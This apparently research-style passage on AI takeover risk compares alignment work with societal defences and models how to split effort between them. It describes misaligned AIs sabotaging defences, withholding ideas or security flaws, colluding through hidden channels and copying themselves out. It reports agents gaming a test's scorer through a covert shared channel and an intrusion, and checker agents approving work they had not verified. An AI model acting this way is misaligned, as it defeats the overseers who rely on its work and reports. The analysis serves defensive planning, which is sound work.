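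The most worrying result for alignment is that people were bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Developers know far more about AI than these participants knew about policy, and they can run tests instead of relying on a conversation. But if an AI produced most of the evidence for its own safety, developers might also face more claims than they had time to check.

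It is uncertain how a takeoff would change AI's persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. If training methods matter more than size, automated researchers might improve persuasion quickly. But there may be limits to how far anyone can change people's minds, and experiments on today's models cannot show where those limits are.

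### An AI to check the arguments

Buterin's answer to super-persuasion is to give people their own AI systems, which would run on their devices, be loyal to them and warn them of manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a user's phone. People facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less intelligent. Buterin also wants a more fragmented internet, so that no single system can shape what everyone sees.

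He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult in the few years *AI 2027* allows. He would settle for protecting the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo doubts that a suitable analyst would exist. In his scenario, no rival American company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leader's. China's leading AI might be capable enough, but it is misaligned too, and American officials would have good reason not to trust it anyway. If a smaller company discovered how to make an AI loyal in 2028, the discovery would come too late, and the leading AI might sabotage the company's work.

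The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that humans may not need to build a loyal AI by then if they can learn to tell whether an AI is aligned. The misaligned AIs would have to stop humans from learning how. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

A model can check many of the factual claims made by a more capable persuader, at least when the answers are already online. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of claims made by all the models, including larger ones such as GPT-4.5. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

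But removing false claims would leave much of the AI's persuasive power intact. About 81% of the claims in those experiments were accurate, and telling one model to make facts up did not make it significantly more persuasive. An AI could mislead an official with selected true facts, or cite new research that no weaker system could evaluate. In those cases, the checker's ability would need to be much closer to the persuader's.

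Yudkowsky's doubt that people would build defences in advance applies here too. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Message Checker, which already helps people check links and rumours, is a modest counterexample. Scams give ordinary people a reason to want such tools before a takeoff begins. Politicians and developers would need a tool that can test a leading AI's arguments that it can be trusted, and there is much less of a market for that.

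## Which defences would still work if the most capable AIs were misaligned?

Almost any defence that people ask AI to design, such as an AI tool that checks a persuader's arguments, is only as trustworthy as the AI that builds it. If the most capable AIs are misaligned, they could build society's defences badly on purpose. The failure of alignment would then cause hardening to fail too, even in a slow takeoff.

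Misalignment would weaken some defences much more than others. Air filters installed years earlier would keep working regardless of the AI's goals. A cyber defence system run by the misaligned AI would be nearly useless against that AI, although it might still stop criminals.

### When the AI builds the defences

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Demski pointed out that Buterin relies on defensive technology, but in *AI 2027* AIs develop all of that technology, and the best of them belong to one coalition. If any single defence stood in the way of a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

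Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to one of Buterin's more futuristic ideas, a wearable device that prints and injects whatever its owner needs to survive an infection or a poison. Buterin thinks somebody would probably have such a device in a world that had cured ageing. Kokotajlo agrees, if an aligned superintelligence exists to develop it. If the only superintelligences are misaligned, he argues, they would sabotage the device to the extent that doing so helped their long-term plans.

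The earlier two-world example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI-built defences provide half of hardening's protection and always fail against a misaligned AI.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Chance that alignment fails | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Chance that hardening fails, if nobody sabotages it | 0.4 | 0.95 | |
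| Chance that hardening fails, if AI built half of it | 0.7 | 0.975 | |
| Takeover risk without sabotage | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.227 |
| Takeover risk with sabotage | 0.14 | 0.585 | 0.274 |

Hardening now removes about 15% of the risk instead of 29%. About 90% of the increase in risk comes from the slow world, because hardening already offered little protection in the fast world. A slow takeoff gives society more time to build defences, but much of that advantage is lost if society uses a misaligned AI to build them.

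The figure of one half is invented, and sabotage on that scale is not certain. A misaligned AI would also have reason to protect itself from criminals and rival AIs, so it might build many defences well and sabotage only the few that could stop it. Defences that people or weaker AIs built earlier might escape sabotage altogether.

### Could people catch the sabotage?

Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back good defences without being detected. He proposed that developers ask their AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend society, and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, this is some evidence that the AI is withholding ideas. The developers can then train it to stop, which might even remove the misalignment.

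Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to OpenAI. If its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, he argued, they would develop better ways of governing the company and lobby to make these compulsory for everyone. They have not done so, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no strong consensus that they obviously should. Similarly, a misaligned AI could conspicuously fund many defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop it. Suspicious employees could not show that the AI was malicious and didn't merely have different priorities.

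Suspicion might not turn into agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest AI would typically miss ten of the experts' 50 ideas, give or take three, because people and AIs think differently. A misaligned AI withholds five more ideas, and the experts happen to think of two of them. The comparison would then find twelve gaps, which is within the normal range, so the AI's defenders could reasonably say that nothing was wrong.

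Davidson's test would still help the developers even if they couldn't prove that the AI was malicious. They could add all twelve missing ideas to their plans, including the two that the AI left out on purpose. They could also run the same test on an unrelated subject, such as defences against earthquakes. If the AI missed far more of the experts' ideas about AI takeover than about earthquakes, an innocent explanation would be harder to believe.

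The test has two larger weaknesses. It cannot reveal ideas that no human expert would have, and these might be the most valuable ones a superintelligence could offer. It also compares only proposals, so an AI could suggest every good idea and then carry some out badly. Training might make matters worse if the AI learned to match what the experts already knew and keep hiding the rest. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make this much effort, and that it was "pretty unclear" how much it would help.

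### Do different AIs make the same mistakes?

Demski expects that having one company's AI inspect a defence built by another company's AI would help less than it seems to, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that models which look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

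Researchers have measured this similarity by comparing models' wrong answers. Two good models will often agree because both are right, but two wrong answers need not match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models guess at random among wrong answers |
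|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two human students would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. It is more troubling that accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

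On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. In the same regression, agreement was 13 or 14 points higher for two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, company mattered slightly more than accuracy, so the balance depends on the models and questions. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

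Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for how accurate each model is and how confident it is in each answer. Their score compares the agreement they observe with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

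A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of one means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The similarity of their mistakes rose strongly with capability.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were right, without showing them the correct answers. All nine favoured models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for the judged model's actual accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family as only 67% correct. An AI inspector might therefore approve a flawed defence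 because it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that built the defence.

Evidence from forecasts of real events is similar but less clear. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

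However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus what happened, and what happened is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The 0.77 figure therefore exaggerates how much the models share blind spots. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models are still more alike than human forecasters are.

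This similarity also makes combining models less useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to measure diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also concludes.

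A second model is still better than none, since even the most similar pairs usually differ somewhere. None of these experiments measured misalignment. Two models can make the same mistakes on chemistry questions without having the same goals, or both seek power despite making different mistakes. The results make it more plausible that companies using similar methods would end up with similarly misaligned models, but they don't show how likely this is.

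### Would misaligned AIs inform on each other?

Finnveden expects that several misaligned AIs would probably work together if they all wanted power. If there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, he thinks they would want to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, and would be able to coordinate to do it.

Davidson asked why an AI would rather make a deal with other AIs than with people. One AI would be enough to betray the plot, and people could offer it a reward through legal institutions they intend to uphold. Its fellow conspirators' promises would be less believable because they are planning to lie and break the law. Davidson compares them to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have undermined the rule of law. He adds that the reward need not be a large share of the world's future resources if the AI values additional resources much less than the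 first it receives.

Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. Very capable AIs could probably communicate in secret. He also puts the chance that people would make a generous enough offer below 50%, even if such an offer would work. At some level of ability, the AIs' accusations might also become too complicated for people to judge. Davidson thought that some evidence would stay simple, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, was more pessimistic and argued that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful to it.

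Davidson's hope also depends on how alike the AIs are. Imagine ten misaligned AIs, each with a 10% chance of informing on the others. The chance that at least one informs is 65% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they reason so similarly that they all make the same choice. The hope is therefore strongest when the AIs were trained in very different ways, and the evidence on shared mistakes counts somewhat against it.

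AI agents have already cooperated to get around a check on their work. *PROVE* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another turned a store of software packages into a shared message board. They then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed them. Independent investigators found that the agents were trying to make the test's scoring system pass tasks that nobody could solve, so they were cheating, not trying to take power. But the incident supports Finnveden's view that AIs can find a way to communicate.

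*PROVE* also describes a much simpler experiment in which nobody told the agents to cheat. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work and were supposed to approve it only after reading a complete log. The log was too long to send, so they had to reject everything. After learning that they had been wrong to reject correct work, both began to approve work without the complete log. People who use AIs to inspect each other's defences could create the same problem by accident if they reward quick approval.

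### Three tests for a defence

Three questions help to sort defences when the most capable AIs might be misaligned. Is the defence in place before the AIs become dangerous? Does it work even if nobody notices an attack and responds? Can people check it without trusting one of those AIs?

A misaligned AI could design an excellent air filter, and people could use it safely if they could measure how much it removes from the air and inspect what else it contains. People therefore don't have to build such defences by hand, but checking them must be much easier than designing them.

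| Defence | In place beforehand? | Works without a response? | Can people check it without trusting a leading AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters and germ-killing lamps | If installed in time | Yes, while the power is on | Yes, with simple instruments |
| Stockpiled respirators | If bought and handed out in time | No, people have to put them on | Yes, by testing samples |
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes, at companies that do it | Partly, since staff may have to review suspicious orders | Partly, with test orders for known dangers |
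| Software with a mathematical proof | If it has replaced older software | Yes | Mostly, if people understand what it proves |
| AI-run cyber defence | Yes | No | Hardly, beyond the individual flaws it reports |
| Emergency institutions | Yes, if governments prepare them | No | Yes, through drills without AI |

These answers are judgements, and no defence passes all three tests unconditionally. DNA screening is a typical mixed case. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and inspectors can place harmless test orders to see whether a company catches listed sequences. Inspectors can't easily test whether it would catch a new dangerous sequence invented by a superintelligence, and an attacker with its own equipment could make the DNA without placing an order.

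Buterin favours defences that make the world less vulnerable over those that require a powerful authority to watch everyone. He calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down the wolves. One of his reasons is that a powerful AI could take over the authority's surveillance and use it to attack. Kokotajlo shares the preference but thinks such defences are sometimes impractical. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He regards superintelligence as a similar case, in which the most capable AIs have to be aligned but weaker misaligned ones may be tolerable.

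### Clean air and respirators

Buterin's case for passive protection is strongest in biodefence. Of the three parts of his 18-fold reduction in the spread of disease (cleaner air, rapid tests and a boost to the immune system), cleaner air is the most likely to keep working against a misaligned AI. The tests need software to interpret them and people to act on the results, and the AI could interfere with both. An immune treatment is hard to check if an AI designed it.

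Whether it would be enough depends on how easily the disease spreads. Epidemiologists measure this by the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if measures bring this number below one.

| Protection that still works | Reduction in spread | Disease with a reproduction number of 3 | Measles, with a reproduction number of 12 to 18 |
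|---|---|---|---|
| Air, tests and immune boost | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Air and immune boost | 6-fold | 0.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Air only | 4-fold | 0.75 | 3 to 4.5 |

Clean air alone would stop some less contagious diseases but only slow measles. An AI that designs a pathogen can choose how easily it spreads, so defenders should expect something closer to measles.

The benefit of clean air also depends on how much transmission happens in the places that have it. If clean air cuts infection fourfold in those places and does nothing elsewhere, the milder disease stops spreading only if they normally account for at least 89% of transmission. If they account for only half, spread falls by a factor of 1.6. A programme that reached offices and schools but left out homes and buses might therefore slow an epidemic without stopping it. Reducing spread also helps less if the attacker releases the pathogen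 in every major city at once, as in *AI 2027*, because the release itself then infects a larger share of the victims.

Buterin would add monitoring that reads all the genetic material in the environment and flags unfamiliar viruses. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they look for known sequences. He thinks the monitoring would also catch an attack that combined several germs and chemicals, each harmless alone. That would make a secret release much riskier for the attacker. But monitoring is adaptive hardening, and a misaligned AI that ran the analysis could fail to report its own weapon.

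In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Viliam argued that the AI would plan around even the passive defences. It could make preparing for disaster seem foolish, so that few people bothered. It could keep a list of everyone who had air filters and kill them by other means. It could also poison the water and send drones on the same day, and it might sell filters that stopped every virus except one.

That last trick would be difficult, as Viliam partly concedes. A filter catches particles mainly because of their size and movement, so a laboratory can test it with harmless particles of the same size. Far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates human skin, is harder to test fully because some germs resist it better than others, though people can still measure a lamp's output with a light meter.

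The rest of Viliam's argument is stronger. Clean air protects against only one method of attack, and filters and lamps stop working if the attacker cuts off the electricity. Buterin accepts that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). He argues that these weapons could not deliver the sudden, clean victory the scenario describes. Forcing the attacker to use several weapons at once would at least give it more ways to fail.

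Respirators need no electricity, and an illustrative calculation suggests they could be affordable. If a reusable respirator costs $30 and factories can make 20 million a month, one for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost about $10 billion and take 17 months to produce. Equipping a tenth of the population, such as the people who run power, water, food and hospitals, would cost about $1 billion and take less than two months. A government could do that even during a fairly fast takeoff if it decided to at the start. But respirators protect only people who put them on in time, so they depend on somebody detecting the attack.

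### Software that people can check

Many of these defences also rely on computers. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that secure software is a precondition for defence in other areas, because an attacker that controls the computers can turn off whatever they run. The most promising way to build secure software is formal verification, in which programmers write an exact specification of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the program always does it.

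Formal verification suits a world with untrustworthy AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A misaligned AI could write both the program and the proof. A checking program small enough for people to inspect line by line would accept the proof only if every step followed, so the AI's motives would matter much less.

People may still specify the wrong thing, since a program can provably obey a rule that fails to keep anyone safe. Buterin also expects such flaws to survive, because human intentions are complicated, but he thinks a goal as narrow as keeping attackers out of life-support equipment is simple enough to specify correctly. Ruthenis, discussing deals with a superintelligence, raised the more worrying possibility that it could write proofs that exploit bugs in the checker, or specifications that people would predictably misunderstand. Using several separately written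 checkers would reduce the danger from bugs, but they might share some faults, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The main practical obstacle has been the amount of labour that proofs require. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls everything else that runs on a computer. Its developers completed their main proof in 2009 and reported that it took about 20 person-years of work for roughly 9,000 lines of code. A modern operating system has tens of millions of lines. AI that writes proofs could enormously reduce the human work involved, and writing proofs is one of the few security jobs that people could safely give to an AI they did not trust.

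Replacing old software would take longer. Peterson and colleagues pointed out in the late 2010s that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each part of a program only the permissions it needs, so that a break-in does not spread. But the world had already built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on less secure foundations. Several projects, including seL4 and a hardware design called CHERI, aimed to let secure systems develop alongside the old ones, but none had been widely adopted by then.

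Peterson and colleagues compare the task to earthquake safety, where building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings gradually as they renovate. Such a programme might take decades, so it would have to begin long before a takeoff. They don't expect a crisis to speed it up, because they think organisations would respond to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods that don't work. Unfamiliar ones would seem too risky in an emergency. They think electricity grid software is by far the most urgent place to start. An attack on it could leave a region of several American states without power for months, and the insurer Lloyd's has estimated damage of up to $1 trillion.

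### A head start for cyber defenders

Developers can improve security faster through early access, which lets selected defenders use a new model before anyone else to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to everyone. Downloadable models lag behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so early access could give defenders several months before outsiders had a comparable tool.

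How much a model's bug reports help defenders depends on who the attacker is. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a misaligned model finds them all but reports only 90. Fixing those 90 makes defenders much safer from criminals and weaker AIs, which may never find the other ten. It makes them hardly any safer from the model itself, which can still get in through the flaws it withheld.

People can check each flaw the model reports by reproducing it, but they can't so easily check that no others exist. They could plant some flaws in the code and see whether the model reports them, though a clever model might recognise the planted ones. A second company's model could also search, but if the two models have similar blind spots or goals, it may miss or withhold some of the same flaws. Early access therefore works best when defenders use the time to replace fragile software as well as patch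 it.

AI that defends a network in real time is even harder to check, because it acts too fast for people to review each decision. It also needs wide access to do its job, so if it is misaligned, it is an attacker already inside the network. A less capable AI that people trust more might protect the most important systems better, even though it would stop fewer outside attacks.

### Institutions that can manage without AI

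RAND has also looked at how society could keep functioning when AI goes wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) sets aside human extinction and considers a future of frequent, smaller AI accidents. Jackson argues that countries that handle these accidents well could gain more from AI in the long run than countries that merely develop it first.

Several of his recommendations would also be useful against a misaligned AI. Companies that run power, water and communications should keep the ability to operate by hand or with older systems, in case they can no longer trust their AI. Limits on how many actions an AI may take per hour, and on which systems it can reach, would stop a local problem from spreading. People can check these measures directly. For example, a water company can turn its AI off for a day to see whether it can manage without it.

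However, fallbacks become less likely to survive as AI becomes more useful. Jackson acknowledges that older methods may be less efficient and that maintaining them alongside automation has real costs. A company whose competitors have abandoned manual operation will be tempted to do the same. If it does, its staff will gradually forget how to operate manually. This could happen as easily in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

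Jackson expects a long negotiation if officials want to cut off a data centre because they think it hosts a harmful AI, whereas firefighters clearly have the authority to cut off power to a burning building. The centre may also run many other customers' systems, so turning it all off could harm hospitals or banks. He recommends that operators build a way to shut down a single customer's AI, and that governments decide beforehand who has the authority to order it. He warns that without this preparation, there might not be enough time to work out what to shut down.

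Jackson's accidents involve AI that malfunctions without anticipating how people will respond. A misaligned AI might copy itself to other data centres before anyone acted, or make society too dependent on it to turn it off. Emergency institutions would therefore be much more useful against an early, clumsy attempt to take power than against a well-prepared one. But governments can justify these institutions by ordinary accidents and disasters, without first agreeing that AI might attempt a takeover.

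### What an imperfect defence can achieve

A defence that a superintelligence could eventually defeat may still lower the risk of takeover, for example by stopping earlier, weaker attempts. Suppose a misaligned AI's first attempt has a 50% chance of success against society as it is and a 20% chance against a better-prepared one. If the attempt fails, there is a 50% chance that people shut the AI down for good. Otherwise it tries again later and succeeds, with or without the preparations. The overall chance of takeover is 75% without the preparations and 60% with them.

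This works only if the AI acts early and people notice. A patient AI might see the better defences and wait until it was sure of winning. Defenders could also waste a warning by blocking an attack automatically and not investigating who was behind it.

Defences that only delay a misaligned AI can still help if the delay is long enough to be useful. Suppose better defences mean an attacker must be four times as capable, on some scale. That delays the attack by a year if AI capability doubles every six months, but by only two months if it doubles every month. Accelerating growth would shorten the delay further and put defenders who are behind at a greater disadvantage. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that steady exponential growth would preserve the ratio between a leading AI and its rivals, but that faster-than-exponential growth would widen even a small lead.

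The most valuable use of a delay might be alignment work. Suppose the next system has a 60% chance of being misaligned, and hardening fails against a misaligned system 90% of the time. The chance of takeover is then 54%. If defences hold off the danger for a year, and researchers use that year to reduce the chance of misalignment to 45%, the chance of takeover falls to 40.5%. Hardening would still fail against a misaligned system 90% of the time, so judging it only by how many attacks it stopped would miss this benefit entirely.

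The delay has to come before developers hand control to the system they are worried about. If a misaligned AI is already doing most of the alignment research, it can sabotage that work just as it could sabotage society's defences, a parallel Davidson also drew. An extra year would then help mainly if people, or AIs they had better reason to trust, did enough of the research to notice the sabotage.

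## How does the best division of effort change with the odds of a fast takeoff?

As the odds of a fast takeoff rise from 5% to 20%, the best share of extra effort to put into alignment might rise from about a tenth to nearly all of it, or it might stay at zero. A short calculation shows that the answer depends mainly on how much extra work achieves in a fast takeoff, which can't be inferred from how often alignment and societal hardening fail.

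### One unit of effort

Suppose a planner has one unit of effort to add to the work already under way. A share *x* goes to alignment and the rest, *1 − x*, goes to hardening. World *w* has probability *p(w)* and a starting risk *R(w)*, which is the chance that both defences would fail there without the extra effort. The effort reduces this risk as follows:

*remaining risk in world w = R(w) × exp(−(α(w) × x + β(w) × (1 − x)))*

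The term exp(−*k*) is 1 when *k* is zero and shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. The numbers α and β measure the marginal effects of alignment and hardening in that world. If α is 0.69, a full unit of alignment work halves the risk. If α is 0.05, the same work removes about 5% of the risk, and if α is 1.5, it removes about 78%. In the earlier close-race example, better defences cut hardening's failure rate from 95% to 80%. If that took the whole unit of effort, β would be 0.17.

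Economists have used similar formulas for related problems. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending reduces the chance of extinction exponentially, except for a part that spending cannot remove. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory in which each fixed increase in safety knowledge halves the danger. Jones asks how much to spend in total, and Gan asks whether the computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research, but neither considers how to divide effort between alignment and hardening.

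### Finding the best split

Imagine moving a tiny amount of effort, *d*, from hardening to alignment. In each world, the remaining risk *r(w)* falls by *r(w) × (α(w) − β(w)) × d*. It rises instead if hardening is the more effective defence there, because α − β is then negative. Weighting these changes by the probability of each world gives the effect on total risk. At the best split, moving effort in either direction no longer helps, so the changes cancel out:

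*Σ p(w) × r(w) × (α(w) − β(w)) = 0*

There is only one such point, unless α equals β in every world. As alignment's share grows, each further transfer of effort to it removes less risk in worlds where alignment works better, because less risk remains there. It also adds more risk in worlds where hardening works better, because the risk there has grown. All the effort should go to alignment if the sum is still positive when alignment's share is 100%, and to hardening if the sum is already negative when that share is zero.

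With a single known world, the sum has one term, and its sign depends only on whether α is larger than β, so all the effort should go to the more effective defence. The same is true of several worlds if one defence is more effective in all of them. In this model, splitting effort helps only when the more effective defence differs between worlds.

### From 5% odds to 20%

The following numbers are invented. They represent the view that hardening helps a lot if society has time but hardly at all in a fast takeoff, while alignment work helps at either speed. The starting risks come from the earlier two-world example.

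| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk, R | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Effect of alignment work, α | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effect of hardening, β | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Risk if all effort goes to alignment | 0.049 | 0.256 |
| Risk if all effort goes to hardening | 0.018 | 0.542 |

Let *q* be the probability of a fast takeoff. The condition for the best split is then:

*q × 0.57 × 0.75 × exp(−(0.05 + 0.75x)) = (1 − q) × 0.08 × 1 × exp(−(1.5 − x))*

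The 0.75 and the 1 are the gaps between α and β in the two worlds. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *x* gives:

*x = (ln(q / (1 − q)) + 3.126) / 1.75*

A result below zero means that alignment should get nothing, and a result above one means that it should get everything.

| Odds of a fast takeoff | Best share for alignment | Takeover risk with the best split | All on hardening | All on alignment |
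|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| 15% | 80% | 7.8% | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 99% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 9.0% |

The best division gives alignment no effort if the odds of a fast takeoff are below about 4%, and all of it if they are above about 20%. The switch happens at fairly low odds because a fast takeoff is so dangerous. At 10% odds, it accounts for 44% of the starting risk. If the starting risk in a fast takeoff were only 0.08, the same as in a slow one, a mix would be best between odds of 24% and 64%.

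Small errors in the split matter little. At 10% odds of a fast takeoff, dividing the effort equally leaves almost the same risk as the ideal 53%. Even the ideal split lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point compared with giving everything to alignment.

### When alignment work also achieves little

Now suppose that extra alignment work is as ineffective as hardening in a fast takeoff, so that α falls from 0.8 to 0.05 there and nothing else changes. The gap between α and β in the fast world is then zero, so the condition depends only on the slow world. Hardening should get all the effort unless a fast takeoff is certain. If the odds of a fast takeoff are 20%, putting everything into hardening leaves a risk of 12.3%, compared with 14.7% if everything goes to alignment.

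At 20% odds of a fast takeoff, the best share of effort for alignment has thus gone from 99% to zero, although each defence's starting failure rate in each world and the correlation between their failures haven't changed.

The correlation can also change without affecting the split. Suppose hardening initially fails every time at either speed, and alignment fails 8% of the time in a slow takeoff and 57% in a fast one. The covariance between the two failure rates is now zero, because hardening's rate doesn't vary. But the starting risks are still 0.08 and 0.57, so with the original values of α and β the best splits are the same as in the table.

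Correlated failure therefore doesn't determine the best division of effort by itself. It can concentrate risk in fast-takeoff scenarios, which gives more weight to work that is effective in them, but this matters only if such work exists.

Arguments about priorities often go from how likely a defence is to fail to how much to spend on it, without asking how much more effort would help. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that society should invest in resilience now, because alignment can't be guaranteed in general and aligned systems could still cause harm collectively. That is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone. But even if alignment can't be perfected, it could still be where additional effort helps most, and the paper accepts that alignment research has value.

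The opposite worry is that giving all the effort to one defence abandons layering. Dung and Mai prefer several layers to what they call the "unitary model", which relies on one extremely dependable technique, because they doubt that any technique can be dependable enough. The allocation model is compatible with this view because it divides only the extra effort. Existing hardening still stops some takeover attempts even if alignment gets all of it.

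### Two kinds of fast takeoff

People disagree about whether a fast takeoff would lead to a contest or a sudden defeat, and a single value of β for every fast takeoff doesn't reflect that disagreement. Suppose the two are equally likely if takeoff is fast, and that β is still 0.05 in a sudden defeat but 0.8 in a contest, where extra hardening would then help as much as extra alignment. At 20% odds of a fast takeoff, the best share of effort for alignment falls from 99% to 60%. It falls to 34% if hardening is as useful in a contest as in a slow takeoff, with a β of 1.5.

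A planner could therefore learn more from finding out whether fast takeoffs tend to produce contests than from refining the odds of a fast takeoff. But there is little evidence on hardening to work from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested, and finds little concrete evidence of how well most measures work, so estimates of β are mostly guesses even for today's AI.

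The best mix of hardening measures may also change as attackers improve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks on the financial system and preventing them. A mix is best only below a certain level of attacker capability, and above that level the whole budget should go to prevention. The threshold is lower if detection makes extreme losses more likely. This is a theorem about a simplified financial system, but it resembles the case for moving from adaptive to passive hardening if attackers are likely to be very capable.

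### Why this is not an investor's diversification

Investors diversify to make their returns steadier, sometimes accepting a slightly lower average return. For example, someone who owns shares in both an umbrella maker and an ice-cream company does reasonably well in any weather. *When portfolio theory can help environmental investment planning reduce climate risk* applies this reasoning to 26 conservation cases. Diversifying worked well when some investments tended to do well in the climate scenarios where others did badly, or when the second-best investment was almost as good as the best.

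A planner who wants the lowest chance of AI takeover has no reason to favor a project just because it works equally well in fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose the two are equally likely. One project would cut the risk by two percentage points at either speed, while another would cut it by five points in a slow takeoff and do nothing in a fast one. The second project is better because it cuts the risk by 2.5 points on average, compared with two for the first, even though there is a 50% chance it will do nothing.

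Snowden (2019) makes the same point about charity in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, arguing that we should reject risk aversion when our choices affect other people's welfare, and that in simple cases this means giving to only one charity. Tomasik (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about large charities that can use much more money. He recommends spreading donations among small, new ones, because extra money soon becomes less useful to each and because donors learn from funding several projects. Hardening is probably more like the small, new charities. Fitting a few schools with air filters might be worthwhile partly because it would show how well a national programme could work.

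*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, however, argues that wanting to avoid risk or disliking unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide donations. But dividing them can be expensive. In an experiment by Null, 200 donors divided a gift between charities, some of which would receive more matching money than others. Most supported several development charities with similar missions, and the donors gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. About two thirds of those who split their gifts seemed to enjoy variety, and the rest seemed to be avoiding risk.

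In the allocation model, a mix is best for a different reason, which is that each kind of work has diminishing returns. At 10% odds of a fast takeoff, the first 36% of the effort should all go to hardening, because at first it reduces total risk the most per unit of effort. That makes a slow takeoff so much safer that alignment work becomes equally valuable, and most of the remaining effort should go to alignment.

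### Prevention, response and resilience

The nearest published treatment is by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who consider how to divide a budget between prevention, response and resilience. They write the probability that a given threat causes extinction as:

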